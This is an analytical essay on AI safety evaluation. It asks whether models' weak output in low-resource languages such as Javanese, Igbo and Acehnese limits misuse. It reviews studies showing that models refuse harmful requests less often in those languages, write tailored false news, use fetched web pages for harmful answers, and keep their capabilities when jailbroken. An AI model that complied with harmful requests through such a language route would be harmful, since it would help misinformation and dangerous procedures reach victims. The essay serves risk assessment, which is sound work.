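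An evaluator can repeat the comparison in Javanese with a true and harmless story, such as a report on a village festival.

| Headline only | Headline and summary | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Good article | Good article | The model knows enough and can write |
| Poor article | Good article | It lacks local knowledge but can write |
| Poor article | Poor article | It cannot write well, or did not understand the request |

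The summary should be in English or Indonesian, because a Javanese summary would give the model phrases to copy and make its writing look better than it is.

### Personalised misinformation in four languages

In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) examined whether models can tailor false news to particular readers in English, Portuguese, Russian and Hindi. They used eight models from 2024 or earlier: three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2) and five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models wrote about 1.6 million texts based on 324 false narratives. Most of the texts were meant for a reader from a given country, generation and political camp.

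Quality had several measures. Rules and a language detector picked out malformed texts, which broke off early or were in the wrong language. A model then judged whether each remaining text suited the reader's country, generation and politics. A text that suited all three would score 100%, and one that suited none would score 0%. These are the average scores:

| Model | English | Portuguese | Russian | Hindi |
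|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 97% | 95% | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 91% | 81% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 61% | 54% | 38% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67% | 60% | 52% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 51% | 38% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Vicuna 7B | 53% | 36% | 29% | 30% |

Seven of the eight models did better in English than in Hindi, often by a wide margin. The exception was Claude, which did slightly better in Hindi. The commercial models still tailored most of their Hindi texts to some degree.

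The Hindi scores are the least reliable. The judge was Qwen2.5 7B, and Leite and colleagues do not list Hindi among its officially supported languages. The judge may have missed local references that a Hindi speaker would notice. People also found the task hard. When two annotators labelled the same Hindi texts as personalised or not, their agreement (kappa) was 0.10, barely better than chance, compared with 0.48 for Portuguese.

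The texts that people labelled give a different picture. Fluent speakers, at least one of them a native speaker, read 424 texts, and a third person settled disagreements. Leite and colleagues report the labels by country, and adding up the countries for each language gives this table:

| | English | Portuguese | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts read | 104 | 104 | 112 | 104 |
| Complete false articles without a refusal or warning | 80 | 86 | 61 | 43 |
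| Share of those that were personalised | 35% | 62% | 28% | 51% |

Among complete articles, annotators called the Hindi ones personalised more often than the English ones. This weakens the claim that the models were worse at personalising articles in Hindi, though the samples are too small and the labels too uncertain to show that they were better.

The larger difference is that only 43 of the 104 Hindi texts were complete false articles without a warning, against 80 of the 104 English ones. The models refused relatively little in Hindi, so most of the other Hindi texts were probably malformed. The cause could be weak Hindi, especially in the small open models. It could also be the length limit, which was 1,024 tokens in every language and may have cut off Hindi articles that a model could have finished.

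A model also seems less willing to comply when malformed texts are counted. Qwen complied without a warning in 94% of the well-formed texts it wrote for a particular reader, but in only 70% when malformed ones are included. For Vicuna, the figures are 94% and about 66%. The lower figures are a better estimate of how often someone would get a usable article.

Leite and colleagues also used a classifier to count persuasion techniques, and found an average of 5.5 different techniques in texts for Indian readers and 3.8 in texts for American readers. The classifier may work differently in Hindi and English. The study also did not measure the effect on readers, and using more techniques does not necessarily make a text more persuasive.

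### Languages with less text

Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and a large presence on the web, so these results are weak evidence about Igbo or Acehnese. Two studies from 2026 provide some of the missing evidence.

For *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, Macko (2026) had 16 open models write 17,280 texts in ten European languages, half supporting a false narrative and half opposing it. Three other models scored the texts from 0 to 1 for acceptable language and content quality. English averaged 0.83 for language and 0.96 for content. Estonian, which has about 1.1 million speakers, scored lowest on both, at 0.36 and 0.47.

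But these averages combine very different models. Across all ten languages, Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.93 for language and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B averaged 0.02. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on many laptops, reached 0.90. So the poor average for Estonian mostly reflects the weaker models, and somebody who wanted to write false news in Estonian would choose a better one. An evaluator should look at the best available model for a language rather than the average. The judges were all models, though, and may have scored the Estonian text too high.

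*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) included languages with less text. It tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on 440 requests for articles based on false claims that had spread in eight regions. Each request had a version in Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu, and a native speaker of each language labelled whether the models complied or refused. Both models refused more often in English than in most other languages. In Nepali, Llama complied with more than 97% of the requests about every region. In Urdu, GPT-4o often complied with every request about a region.

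Igbo was an exception, with GPT-4o complying less often than in the other languages. Khan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tends to refuse when its knowledge is imperfect. If so, weak knowledge can make a model either more or less compliant, so its effect has to be measured for each model. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Vykopal and colleagues tested their explanations.

These are non-refusal rates, so a clumsy Igbo article counted the same as a convincing one. To measure competence, the same speakers could also have rated how convincing each article was.

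None of these studies rated the quality of false articles in Igbo, Yoruba, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili, Javanese or Acehnese. The fluency ratings from Sinanta and colleagues were much higher for Javanese than for Acehnese, which suggests that a false article in Javanese could probably pass as local writing, while many readers would notice something odd about one in Acehnese. To test this, evaluators would have to show native speakers true articles by models and by local journalists, and ask which they would believe and share.

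### When a chatbot misinforms by accident

Suppose a mother asks in Javanese whether a vaccine is safe, and the chatbot repeats a false claim that it found online. Nobody meant to deceive her, and her question was harmless, so safety training did not make the chatbot refuse. The harm comes from the model's weak knowledge, which might limit harmful instructions but makes misinformation more likely. Fluency can make the harm worse, because she has less reason to doubt a well-written answer.

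NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audited how ten leading chatbots handled false news claims in seven languages (*AI's Multilingual Failure*, 2025).

| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55.0% |
| Chinese | 51.3% |
| Spanish | 48.0% |
| German | 43.3% |
| English | 43.0% |
| Italian | 38.7% |
| French | 34.3% |

The chatbots failed less often in French and Italian than in English, although English has far more text, so the amount of text in a language can't explain the ranking. NewsGuard blames the quality of the sources, arguing that chatbots favour whatever is most widely available in a language, credible or not, and that state-controlled media dominate in Russian and Chinese.

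NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts both false claims and non-responses as failures. A language could therefore have a high failure rate because chatbots often declined to answer in it, even though declining doesn't misinform anyone. NewsGuard also describes the audit as red-teaming, so the 55% failure rate for Russian is not the share of ordinary Russian questions that get a false answer. The company sells data and services to AI developers, which gives it an interest in the problem.

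A later NewsGuard audit (2025) reported that chatbots spread false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. The 35% includes only false claims, so it can't be compared with the 43% for English.

#### Manipulation or missing sources

Chatbots might repeat propaganda because someone planted it for them, or because they found no better sources. In another report, published in March 2025, NewsGuard said that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard argued that the network was flooding the web to influence chatbots.

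In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute that report. They suggest that most such cases come from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions in English, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Most of the answers that linked to Pravda questioned or rejected the claim.

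Their main evidence is which questions produced links. All 34 links came from the ten questions about obscure claims that the mainstream press had hardly covered, and they appeared in 11% of the answers to those questions. The three questions about well-known claims produced no links in 96 answers. If the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, links should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

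Three questions are a weak basis for that contrast, even when repeated 32 times. Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary and can't rule out that chatbots made up some false claims, or that a campaign could target data voids on purpose. They consider targeting unlikely here because the Pravda sites republish material on every topic, including topics the press covers well.

The two sides partly agree. NewsGuard also attributes the results of its seven-language audit to a shortage of reliable sources in some languages, and Alyukov and colleagues do not dispute that audit. They disagree mainly about how often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims and whether the network deliberately caused the repetition. On the English evidence, data voids explain the pattern of links better than deliberate design does. But a propaganda network can benefit from a data void whether or not it meant to, because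 it may be the only source on the topic.

This matters for low-resource languages, although neither study tested one. Acehnese lacks reliable sources on most topics, so a single website could supply much of what a chatbot finds. The chatbot might also use Indonesian or English sources and give a better answer than it could from Acehnese sources alone. Evaluators who test knowledge in both languages should count false answers separately from "I don't know" responses, because only the false answers misinform people.

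### Testing for dangerous knowledge

Harmful instructions require correct facts, so we can start by testing what a model knows. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 four-choice questions written by experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They removed sensitive material to avoid spreading dangerous information, and asked about related topics instead. A model that knows these topics is more likely to know the dangerous ones.

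Carrying out a dangerous procedure requires certain facts, so a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help much. A high score is weaker evidence that a model can help because, as Li and colleagues point out, the model may still be unable to combine the facts into the right sequence of steps.

A low score on a Javanese translation of the test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because it may have misunderstood or refused questions it could answer in English. Good evidence requires low scores in both languages.

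Low scores in English have also become rarer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that leading models now outperform experts on several tests of biological knowledge. For those models, a test like WMDP no longer gives much reassurance, and evaluators have to test whether the models can put a whole procedure together.

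### How errors add up

A procedure usually works only if every essential step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are right is

P(all right) = pⁿ

If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step of a ten-step procedure right, and the steps are independent, it has about a 35% chance of getting the whole procedure right (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

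| Each step right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

A small gap in per-step accuracy between languages can therefore become a large gap in completed procedures. If a model gets 99% of the steps right in English and 90% in Javanese, it will complete 90% of ten-step procedures correctly in English but only 35% in Javanese. Errors affect a false article less, since readers may not notice one wrong detail in ten.

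This calculation seems to support the weak-generation argument, but it depends on the steps being independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a model writes a ten-step first-aid procedure ten times and gets 90 of the 100 steps right. The ten errors could fall in very different ways:

| Where the ten errors fall | Procedures fully right |
|---|---|
| All in one procedure, which is completely wrong | 9 of 10 |
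| At random | About 3 or 4 of 10 |
| One in each procedure | 0 of 10 |

A model that gets 90% of steps right could give working answers nine times in ten or never, depending on whether its language errors fall in a few answers or in all of them. If it sometimes takes the Acehnese word for "scald" to mean a rash, it will get every step wrong on those occasions and may do well on the others. If it always confuses the words for "teaspoon" and "tablespoon", every recipe for the rehydration drink will contain the same error.

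The calculation also treats every error as a complete failure. In advice for a scald, leaving out the twenty minutes of cooling matters far more than leaving out a clean towel. And it assumes that a person follows the text once without noticing any mistakes. Someone baking bread can see that the dough hasn't risen, ask again and start over. If a baker notices every failed step and has three independent attempts at each, a step that works 90% of the time on one attempt will work 99.9% of the time overall. Trying again helps much less if the model repeats the same error, or if the baker can't tell which step went wrong.

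For these reasons, an evaluator should have an expert judge whole procedures and count how many would work, rather than multiply the scores for single steps. Health advice suits this method because it has quantities, ordered steps and agreed versions. A Javanese-speaking nurse might judge 50 procedures in each language, and the difference in how many would work would estimate how much ability the model loses in Javanese. This is only a rough estimate for harmful instructions, because the web has far more text on first aid than on dangerous procedures.

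### From good text to a finished procedure

People may fail to carry out a procedure even when the written instructions are correct. Hong and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

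The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the chatbot group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. So the chatbots did not measurably help people finish the tasks, even though such models score very well on written tests of biology.

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and did not compare languages. Participants needed enough English to follow written technical instructions, so a low-resource language can't explain the low success rate.

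Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for molecular cloning, one of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to spot such errors or to ask the right follow-up questions. They also point to skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

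The chatbots were of some use, though. Participants with chatbots got further at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. In cell culture, where the models gave usable step-by-step instructions, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference just missed statistical significance, but the chatbot group also finished the task about six days earlier.

The result for the core tasks is also less conclusive than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, which is compatible with a slight reduction in success, no effect or a considerable increase. The models date from mid-2025,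 and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case.

Participants in the trial could repeat each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, and some tasks were open only to those who had completed an earlier one. The people who reached a late task were therefore not a random sample, so their success rate on it can't simply be multiplied by the rates for the earlier tasks.

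A usefulness score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that nine out of ten people who follow the answer will succeed. Poor Javanese could make written help worse, but it would not be the only obstacle, and it may not be the largest one for a difficult laboratory procedure. The quality of the text matters more when a procedure has few steps and uses ordinary equipment, because practical skill then matters less.

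### Harm from wrong advice

Someone who follows incorrect instructions may fail to do the harm they intended and still hurt themselves or people nearby. A usefulness score misses this because it gives a dangerous mistake the same 0 as a refusal. A model that can't give working instructions for a particular harm can therefore still give unsafe answers.

Most people at risk from wrong advice intend no harm. They ask which cleaning products they can use together, how much medicine to give a baby or how to mix a rehydration drink. The risk may be higher in a low-resource language, because the model is more likely to be wrong and the person has fewer reliable pages to check the answer against.

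Accuracy alone does not measure this risk. Suppose two models each answer 100 health questions in Javanese:

| Illustrative results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 60 | 70 |
| Vague, or advises seeing a nurse | 35 | 5 |
| Wrong in a way that could injure someone | 5 | 25 |

Model B gives more correct answers, but also five times as many dangerous ones. If the evaluator reported only accuracy, a clinic choosing between the two models would pick Model B.

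## Whether weak output limits the risk

The weak-generation argument is about people who want to do harm and need a model's help. If the model writes poor Javanese, its answers are less useful to them, which could protect others even when its safety training fails. The argument doesn't apply to people who trust the model, because bad advice hurts them.

### The case for the argument

An answer that nobody can use or believe does little harm. Nonsense in Khmer doesn't help anyone carry out a dangerous procedure, and people who read a false news story in broken Acehnese may conclude that a machine wrote it and not believe it.

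Counts of non-refusals overstate the danger because they include unusable answers. Shen and colleagues found that more than half of GPT-4's non-refusals in low-resource languages were irrelevant. Aziz and colleagues found that three small models failed to refuse 56% of harmful requests in such languages, but that figure includes garbled and irrelevant answers.

Every premise of the argument must hold to support the further conclusion that a low-resource language adds little risk, or is even safer than English.

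### Checking the premises

The argument applies only to text that has to be useful before it can do serious harm, such as a laboratory procedure. A threat or a slur can do it in a few words. Lucas and colleagues give caste-based slurs in South Asia and ethnic targeting in East Africa as examples of local harms that English-trained systems often fail to recognise. A model with very little competence in a language could still produce these.

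A model doesn't necessarily need knowledge and competence in the language of a request to give a harmful answer. Large models share much of their knowledge across languages, and a model only has to write well in the language of its answer, which may be a different one.

Whether models are weak in low-resource languages depends on the model and the language. Leading models from 2024 were weak in Giriama, while at least one newer model answers most exam questions correctly in Yoruba. Nobody has measured how well models perform in most languages. Refusals are also usually weakest in low-resource languages, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for Grok.

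Whether weak output limits the risk may depend on the model, the language and the type of harm. To judge a particular case, an evaluator has to compare how much more often the model attempts harmful requests in that language with how much worse its answers are.

### The break-even point

Let *A* be the share of harmful requests that a model attempts in a language, and *U* the average usefulness of those attempts, from 0 to 1. If harm is proportional to usefulness, the expected harm per request is

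H = A × U

A low-resource language is safer than a high-resource one if

A(low) × U(low) < A(high) × U(high)

Dividing both sides by A(low) × U(high) gives

U(low) / U(high) < A(high) / A(low)

If a model tries to answer five times as many harmful requests in Javanese as in English, Javanese is safer only if its Javanese answers are less than a fifth as useful as its English ones.

In the study by Aziz and colleagues, for example, models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, so they attempted at most 12.1% and 56.1%. The break-even point is therefore 12.1 / 56.1, or about 22%.

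| Model | Not refused, high-resource | Not refused, low-resource | Break-even usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 29.7% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4% | 71.2% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5% | 67.5% | 24% |
| Average | 12.1% | 56.1% | 22% |

If answers in the high-resource languages had an average usefulness of 0.8, those in the low-resource languages would have to average less than about 0.17. Gemma refused far more often than the other two models in both groups of languages, but it has the lowest break-even point because that point depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on their size.

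The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every non-refusal counts as an attempt, so nonsense has to count as 0 in the average usefulness. An evaluator who leaves nonsense out of the average has to leave it out of the attempts as well. If half of the low-resource non-refusals were nonsense, the attempt rate would be 28% and the break-even point would rise to 43%.
- A useful answer does the same harm in both languages. This fails if the model refuses the most dangerous requests in English but attempts them in Khmer.
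- Harm rises in proportion to usefulness. Half of a procedure may in fact be worth nothing.
- Each person asks once and reads the answer in the language of the request.
- The refusal labels are right. In a check by people, the automatic judge that Aziz and colleagues used recorded too many refusals more often than too few, so the true non-refusal rates may be somewhat higher.

Aziz and colleagues did not measure usefulness, so we can't say whether their models were below the break-even point. The models plausibly were, because they did little better than guessing on exam questions in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. The weak-generation argument may well be right for small models like these.

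GPT-4 had a much lower break-even point. When Shen and colleagues tested it, it gave on-topic harmful answers to at most about 2% of requests in high-resource languages and about 22% in low-resource ones. The low-resource languages would therefore have been safer only if harmful answers in them were less than about 9% as useful as those in high-resource languages.

As refusals in English approach 100%, the break-even point approaches zero, and even nearly useless answers in Javanese make it the riskier language. The comparison with English is then a poor measure of how large the risk is. A model that attempts 56% of requests with an average usefulness of 0.01 has an expected harm of only 0.006, however reliably it refuses in English. A language below the break-even point can also still be dangerous if the model is dangerous in English. Evaluators should therefore report H for each language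 as well as the ratio.

### Averages and persistent users

The break-even point describes an average request, but someone who needs only one working answer can ask many times. If 5% of answers are usable and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one usable answer in 50 tries is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Even 14 tries give a slightly better than even chance.

The result depends heavily on independence. Two models could both give usable answers 5% of the time and respond very differently to repeated requests:

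| Illustrative model | One try | 50 tries at the same request |
|---|---|---|
| Each request has a 5% chance of success every time | 5% | 92% |
| 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

The result would be close to the 92% if the model's Javanese breaks down at random, and close to the 5% if the model lacks a fact or keeps making the same error. An evaluator can tell which is closer to the truth by repeating each request several times and checking whether the usable answers all come from the same few requests.

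The user also has to recognise the usable answer. Someone who picks at random from 50 conflicting procedures still has only a 5% chance of choosing a usable one. An expert might recognise the right one, but an expert also needs less help. By contrast, a Javanese speaker can read 50 false news stories and choose the most convincing. Repeated attempts therefore make up for weak output more with misinformation than with technical instructions.

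A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for and block accounts that keep sending harmful requests, but it can't do this for an open model that people run on their own computers.

### Harm to speakers and harm to others

A false story meant for Javanese speakers usually has to work in Javanese, so a model's poor writing gives them some protection. But the same weakness gives them worse answers to honest questions. Lucas and colleagues use the term "Dual Curse" to mean that speakers of low-resource languages get both more harmful and less useful output. Their main figures come from the 2024 test of GPT-4 and are now dated, but a model can still have both faults. Calling the model's weak Javanese a safety feature would count the poor service these speakers receive as a benefit.

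A dangerous procedure written in Javanese can hurt people who don't speak the language. Only the person who carries it out needs to understand it, and that person may also read Indonesian or English. In that case, a model's weak Javanese does little to protect the victims.

An average over all of a model's users can hide harm to speakers of a language that few of them use. Suppose one request in a thousand is in Javanese, and the expected harm per request is ten times as high in Javanese as in other languages. This raises total expected harm by only 0.9%, which a developer might dismiss, even though every Javanese speaker faces ten times the risk. Developers therefore have to break results down by language and by who would be hurt.

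### When the answer is in another language

Whether a model refuses depends largely on the language of the request, while the quality of its writing depends on the language of the answer. A user can therefore make a harmful request in a language where the model refuses poorly and get the answer in a language it writes well. The weak-generation argument doesn't cover this case, because it depends on the model refusing poorly and writing poorly in the same language.

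*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* provides evidence on how often this happens. Ten models received 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that directly helped with the task. The model first decided whether to fetch the page. If it did, it received a saved copy and wrote an answer, which GPT-4o scored for harmfulness. The study varied the language of the request, the page and the answer one at a time. The requests were in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

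When the request was in Igbo or Swahili, four small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) answered in English 71% of the time, and four closed models did so 22% of the time. A model's weak Swahili therefore doesn't limit the harm from many of the answers to Swahili requests, because those answers are in English.

A model that misunderstands a request can't help with it, though, even if it answers in English. The study asked the models to summarise each harmful goal in English. The small models succeeded with 99% of the English requests, but with only 10% to 48% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. The other models succeeded with 60% to 95%.

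Another part of the study tested writing more directly. The model received a request in English and a page in another language, and had to answer in either English or the page's language. When the small models had to write in Igbo or Swahili instead of English, the share of harmful answers fell from 78.6% to 65.4%. An automated check classed only 18% of their harmless answers as real refusals. In another 79%, the answer was unusable or the model cited the language as the problem.

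This is good evidence that weak writing can reduce harm. But the fall came mainly from the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, and the judge still labelled about two thirds of the answers harmful. In the closed models, the share of harmful answers did not clearly change in Igbo or Swahili (a rise of 1.4 percentage points, 95% interval −2.2 to 5.1), and it rose by 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi.

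### When a web page supplies the knowledge

A model that can look things up doesn't have to know a procedure, because it can read the steps on a web page and rewrite them. The page doesn't have to be in the language of the request. Translating only the pages made no consistent difference to how often the models gave harmful answers, which suggests they could use pages in several languages.

The study's main results compare requests in English with requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The last column shows the percentage of responses, among those that could be scored, in which the model both fetched the page and gave a harmful answer.

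| Models | Fetched the page | Harmful answer after fetching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 62% → 92% | 64% → 53% | 32% → 47% |
| Two larger open models | 33% → 40% | 56% → 63% | 19% → 25% |
| Four closed models | 39% → 71% | 47% → 61% | 18% → 43% |

Across all ten models, the share of harmful requests for which the models fetched the page rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in the other six languages. The closed models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, so they were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo, rather than more likely to use the tool in general. Poor translation explains only a little of the increase. In Igbo, the increase was about 27 points for the full set and still 23 points when the study counted only the translations that three automatic judges accepted.

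In the small models, the combined rate rose from 32% to 47%, even though they understood the requests much less well. The share of harmful answers after fetching did fall, to 82% of the English level, as the weak-generation argument would suggest. But the models fetched pages about 1.5 times as often, so the break-even point was 67% of the English level.

Both rates rose in the closed models, so there was no trade-off. These models were good enough at the low-resource languages to follow the request and use the page, but their safety training worked less well in those languages.

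The study can't show how much the pages helped, because it didn't test the same requests without retrieval. It also measured harmfulness rather than usefulness. Of the 296 requests, 80 were for copyrighted text, which a page can supply in full. Page fetching still rose in every group of models when those requests were excluded.

The labels are least certain in the four lower-resource languages, which matter most for this argument. Native speakers checked samples in English, Chinese and Hindi, but not in these four. A second automatic judge agreed with GPT-4o on 73% to 86% of the answers it scored in them, and it labelled fewer of those answers harmful in each language. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the direction of the change.

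An evaluation without web access can still show what information a model can supply on its own. But if people use the model in a product that can search the web, the evaluator has to test that product with search on before claiming that missing knowledge limits the risk.

### Translating finished text

How well a model writes a language such as Javanese also matters less if people can translate a finished English text into it. They would still have to get past the model's refusals in English, but the model wouldn't have to write Javanese. How much weak output limits the risk would then depend on the quality of the translation, which the model's developer doesn't control.

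Current systems translate from low-resource languages much better than into them. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of translation models from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages. The models give "non-trivial" results when translating from all 1,600, but into only about 1,200. "Non-trivial" is a low standard, far below writing that could pass for a local person's. The number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well" is smaller, although it rose from about 200 to over 400.

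Alastruey and colleagues had models translate Bible passages from English into 1,560 languages. General-purpose models could often interpret a poorly supported language, but what they wrote in it frequently did not even remotely resemble the correct text. This supports the argument that weak output limits the risk in the smallest languages.

Good translation no longer needs a very large model. The new systems have between one and eight billion parameters, and they match or beat a general model with 70 billion. A paper in the *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation* (2026) similarly reports that models with two or three billion parameters, trained on the output of a stronger model, often translated low-resource languages as well as systems with up to 70 billion. Translation of this quality can therefore run on an ordinary laptop.

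Errors remain and are hard to see. According to WMT (2026), a yearly conference on machine translation, quality has improved substantially, but a fluent translation can still be seriously misleading. Average scores can hide such mistakes.

A hidden mistake matters more in instructions than in false news. But a rumour has to sound local, and much of the text available for training translation systems in small languages is formal or religious. A false story translated into Acehnese might be grammatical but too formal or religious in style to sound local.

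For false news, translation weakens the limit most where translation into the reader's language is good. Instructions may not need translating at all, since someone who reads English or Indonesian can use the original. Weak output most limits people who read only a language that machines translate badly, and the model also serves these people worst.

### Whether the limit lasts

A model's output is weak in languages where it learned from little text. Developers are working to fix this because people want to use models in languages such as Swahili.

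Suppose a model's answers in Javanese are 15% as useful as its answers in English, and the break-even point, where the two languages are equally risky, is 22%. Javanese is then the safer language. The next version writes better Javanese, and its answers reach 30%. If its refusal rates and the usefulness of its English answers stay the same, the expected harm per request in Javanese doubles, and Javanese becomes the riskier language even though nobody has weakened the safety training.

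Better refusals in English would change the comparison too. If the model attempted only 5% of harmful requests in English instead of 12%, the break-even point would fall from 22% to 9%. Expected harm in Javanese would stay the same, but Javanese might no longer be safer than English.

Better understanding can also help a model refuse a harmful request, but the model still needs training to do so. In the retrieval study, the two larger open models understood the low-resource languages better than the small models did, and the share of harmful requests for which they fetched a page rose by 7 points, compared with 30 for the small models. But the share rose by 32 points for the closed models, which also understood these languages fairly well.

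Research on jailbreaking points to the same conclusion. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a weaker model lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when its safeguards were bypassed, while a stronger one lost only 7.7%. They advise developers not to rely on such losses. This is only indirect evidence about Javanese or Igbo, because the models came from one company and the tests were harmless multiple-choice questions in biology that did not compare natural languages. The losses also came from the bypassing itself, whereas weak output in a low-resource language comes mostly from a shortage of training text, so a stronger model could lose little performance when jailbroken and still write poorly in such a language.

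Weak output will probably limit the risk longest in the languages with the least text. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, which used tests translated into 198 languages, found that existing tests tend to overstate models' ability in low-resource languages because of which languages they include. Good scores in Swahili and Yoruba may therefore lead developers to overestimate a model's ability in Acehnese. If so, weak output is more likely to limit the risk in Acehnese today, but a developer can't rely on that without testing Acehnese.

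### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer may cite a model's weak output as evidence if the claim names the model version, the language and the harm. For example, the developer could report that subject experts and Javanese speakers found no useful answers to 300 harmful requests for technical procedures in Javanese. The test would have to include answers in other languages and any search tools that users have.

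Finding no useful answers in 300 independent tries would support a claim about average risk, but not about persistent users. The 95% upper limit on the true rate would still be about 1%. At that rate, a person who made 50 independent tries would have a 39% chance of getting at least one useful answer. To show that this chance is below 5%, the developer would need roughly 3,000 tries without a useful answer, which would lower the upper limit to about 0.1%.

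The developer may also say that a non-refusal rate overstates the danger if it publishes usefulness scores showing by how much. It may call a language safer than English for a given harm if the usefulness ratio is below the break-even point even after accounting for uncertainty in the attempt rates and the scores.

A model that writes clumsy prose may still have harmful knowledge, and one that rarely produces harmful content isn't necessarily refusing. Results for technical procedures don't apply to slurs or false news, and results in Javanese don't apply to Acehnese. Weak Javanese also doesn't protect people from someone who can use the answer in Indonesian. A developer can't count weak output as a safeguard like safety training, because nobody designed the weakness to stop harm and ordinary product improvements will remove it.

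A developer that cites weak output as a limit on risk should repeat its tests whenever it releases a new version, adds a search or translation tool, or improves the model's writing in the language. If a new version writes better Javanese, for example, the developer should remove weak output from the safety case until it has new results on harmful requests.
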